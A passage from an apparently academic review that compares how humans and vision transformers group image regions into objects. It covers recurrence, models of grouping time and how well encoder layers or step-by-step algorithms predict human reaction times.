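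Experiments that change the model provide better evidence about mechanism. Gram alignment changed the similarities between patches and made reaction times easier to predict, which suggests that these similarities affect how well the model predicts reaction times. A further test could remove the same-object signal from the embeddings and check whether this worsens the predictions more than removing a random part of the same size.

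### Recurrence and the time that grouping takes

Human grouping takes time and involves recurrence, the repeated exchange of signals between and within stages of the visual system. *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* concludes that grouping regions of naturalistic pictures takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, as attention spreads through the interior of each region. One alternative it considers is that the grouping signal starts at an object's edges and fills in the middle. The answer would then depend on how far the dots lie from the edge:

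$$\text{time} = t_0 + C \max(e_1, e_2)$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the distances from each dot to the nearest edge, $C$ is the extra time per degree and $t_0$ is a constant. This model predicts fast answers on narrow parts and near borders, but Adeli and colleagues found slow answers there.

*Natural scene segmentation dynamics reveal iterative Bayesian inference* (Biswas, Vacher and colleagues, 2026) explains the timing by proposing that the visual system repeatedly updates its grouping, combining the image with an expectation that objects are compact, and settles faster when the two agree. People's responses showed the predicted relationship and reflected each participant's own spatial biases.

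Li and colleagues report that some cognitive scientists have argued that a vision transformer's single pass can't refine its representation of objects as binding requires. Li and colleagues reply that an encoder can still learn to represent which patches belong together, citing the signal their probes found. That signal is evidence that some degree of patch grouping doesn't require recurrence, but it doesn't show that an encoder groups image regions the way the brain does.

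The difference between one pass and recurrence is also smaller than it first appears. An ordinary encoder applies a different block at each layer, while a recurrent one applies the same block repeatedly:

$$x_{t+1} = F_t(x_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$$

*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) points out that, with a fixed number of steps, the second network is the same as an ordinary encoder whose layers share their weights. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the layers of many trained encoders fall into a few consecutive phases, each with similar representations, and that repeatedly applying a few blocks can approximate such an encoder. A single pass can therefore refine a representation over many steps. But it uses the same number of steps for every image, and later layers can't send signals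 back to earlier ones.

The layer at which a model settles on the correct answer can also correspond to human reaction time. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested VGGT, a 24-layer transformer, on finding the odd one out among 3D shapes. For each trial, the paper recorded the first layer at which the correct answer appeared and then remained stable. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer. The correlation between layer and reaction time was 0.80 when calculated from averages over groups of trials, but only 0.16 after controlling for the model's confidence.

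Recurrent networks offer a more natural way to model reaction times. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2023) measured how evidence built up as such networks ran. This measure followed patterns in human reaction times on four tasks, including perceptual grouping.

In an earlier study using the same human data, Adeli and colleagues added a step-by-step process to ordinary encoders. Their algorithm starts at the central dot and selects the patches most similar to it. At each step, it adds connected patches that are similar enough, on average, to the selected region, and it gradually lowers the similarity threshold. The predicted reaction time is the number of steps needed to reach the second dot, and the algorithm isn't trained on human times. The best version, using DINOv2, had a correlation of 0.25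 with people's times, compared with 0.10 for a supervised convolutional network.

The algorithm correctly predicted that distance would matter within an object, but it also predicted a distance effect between objects, which people don't show. The algorithm predicts this effect because the selected region eventually crosses the object's border as the threshold falls, and it reaches a near dot before a far one. The step-by-step spread comes from the added algorithm, so even the correct predictions don't show that the encoder itself works this way.

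Both two-dot studies predicted reaction times from a single layer of each encoder. A test closer to the VGGT study would find the layer at which an encoder's same-object signal settles for each pair of dots. If the encoder processed objects as people do, this layer should be later when dots on the same object are farther apart, but distance should matter little for dots on different objects. An encoder might not show this effect, because attention can compare distant patches in a single layer.

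A vision-language model can keep processing an image after its encoder has finished, because the language model can attend to the visual tokens again with each word it generates. Wick found that GPT-5.5 used more reasoning tokens on more crowded search displays, somewhat like a person taking more time to search them. In the usual design, however, this later processing can't change the encoder's patch embeddings, whereas feedback in the brain can change the activity of earlier visual areas.
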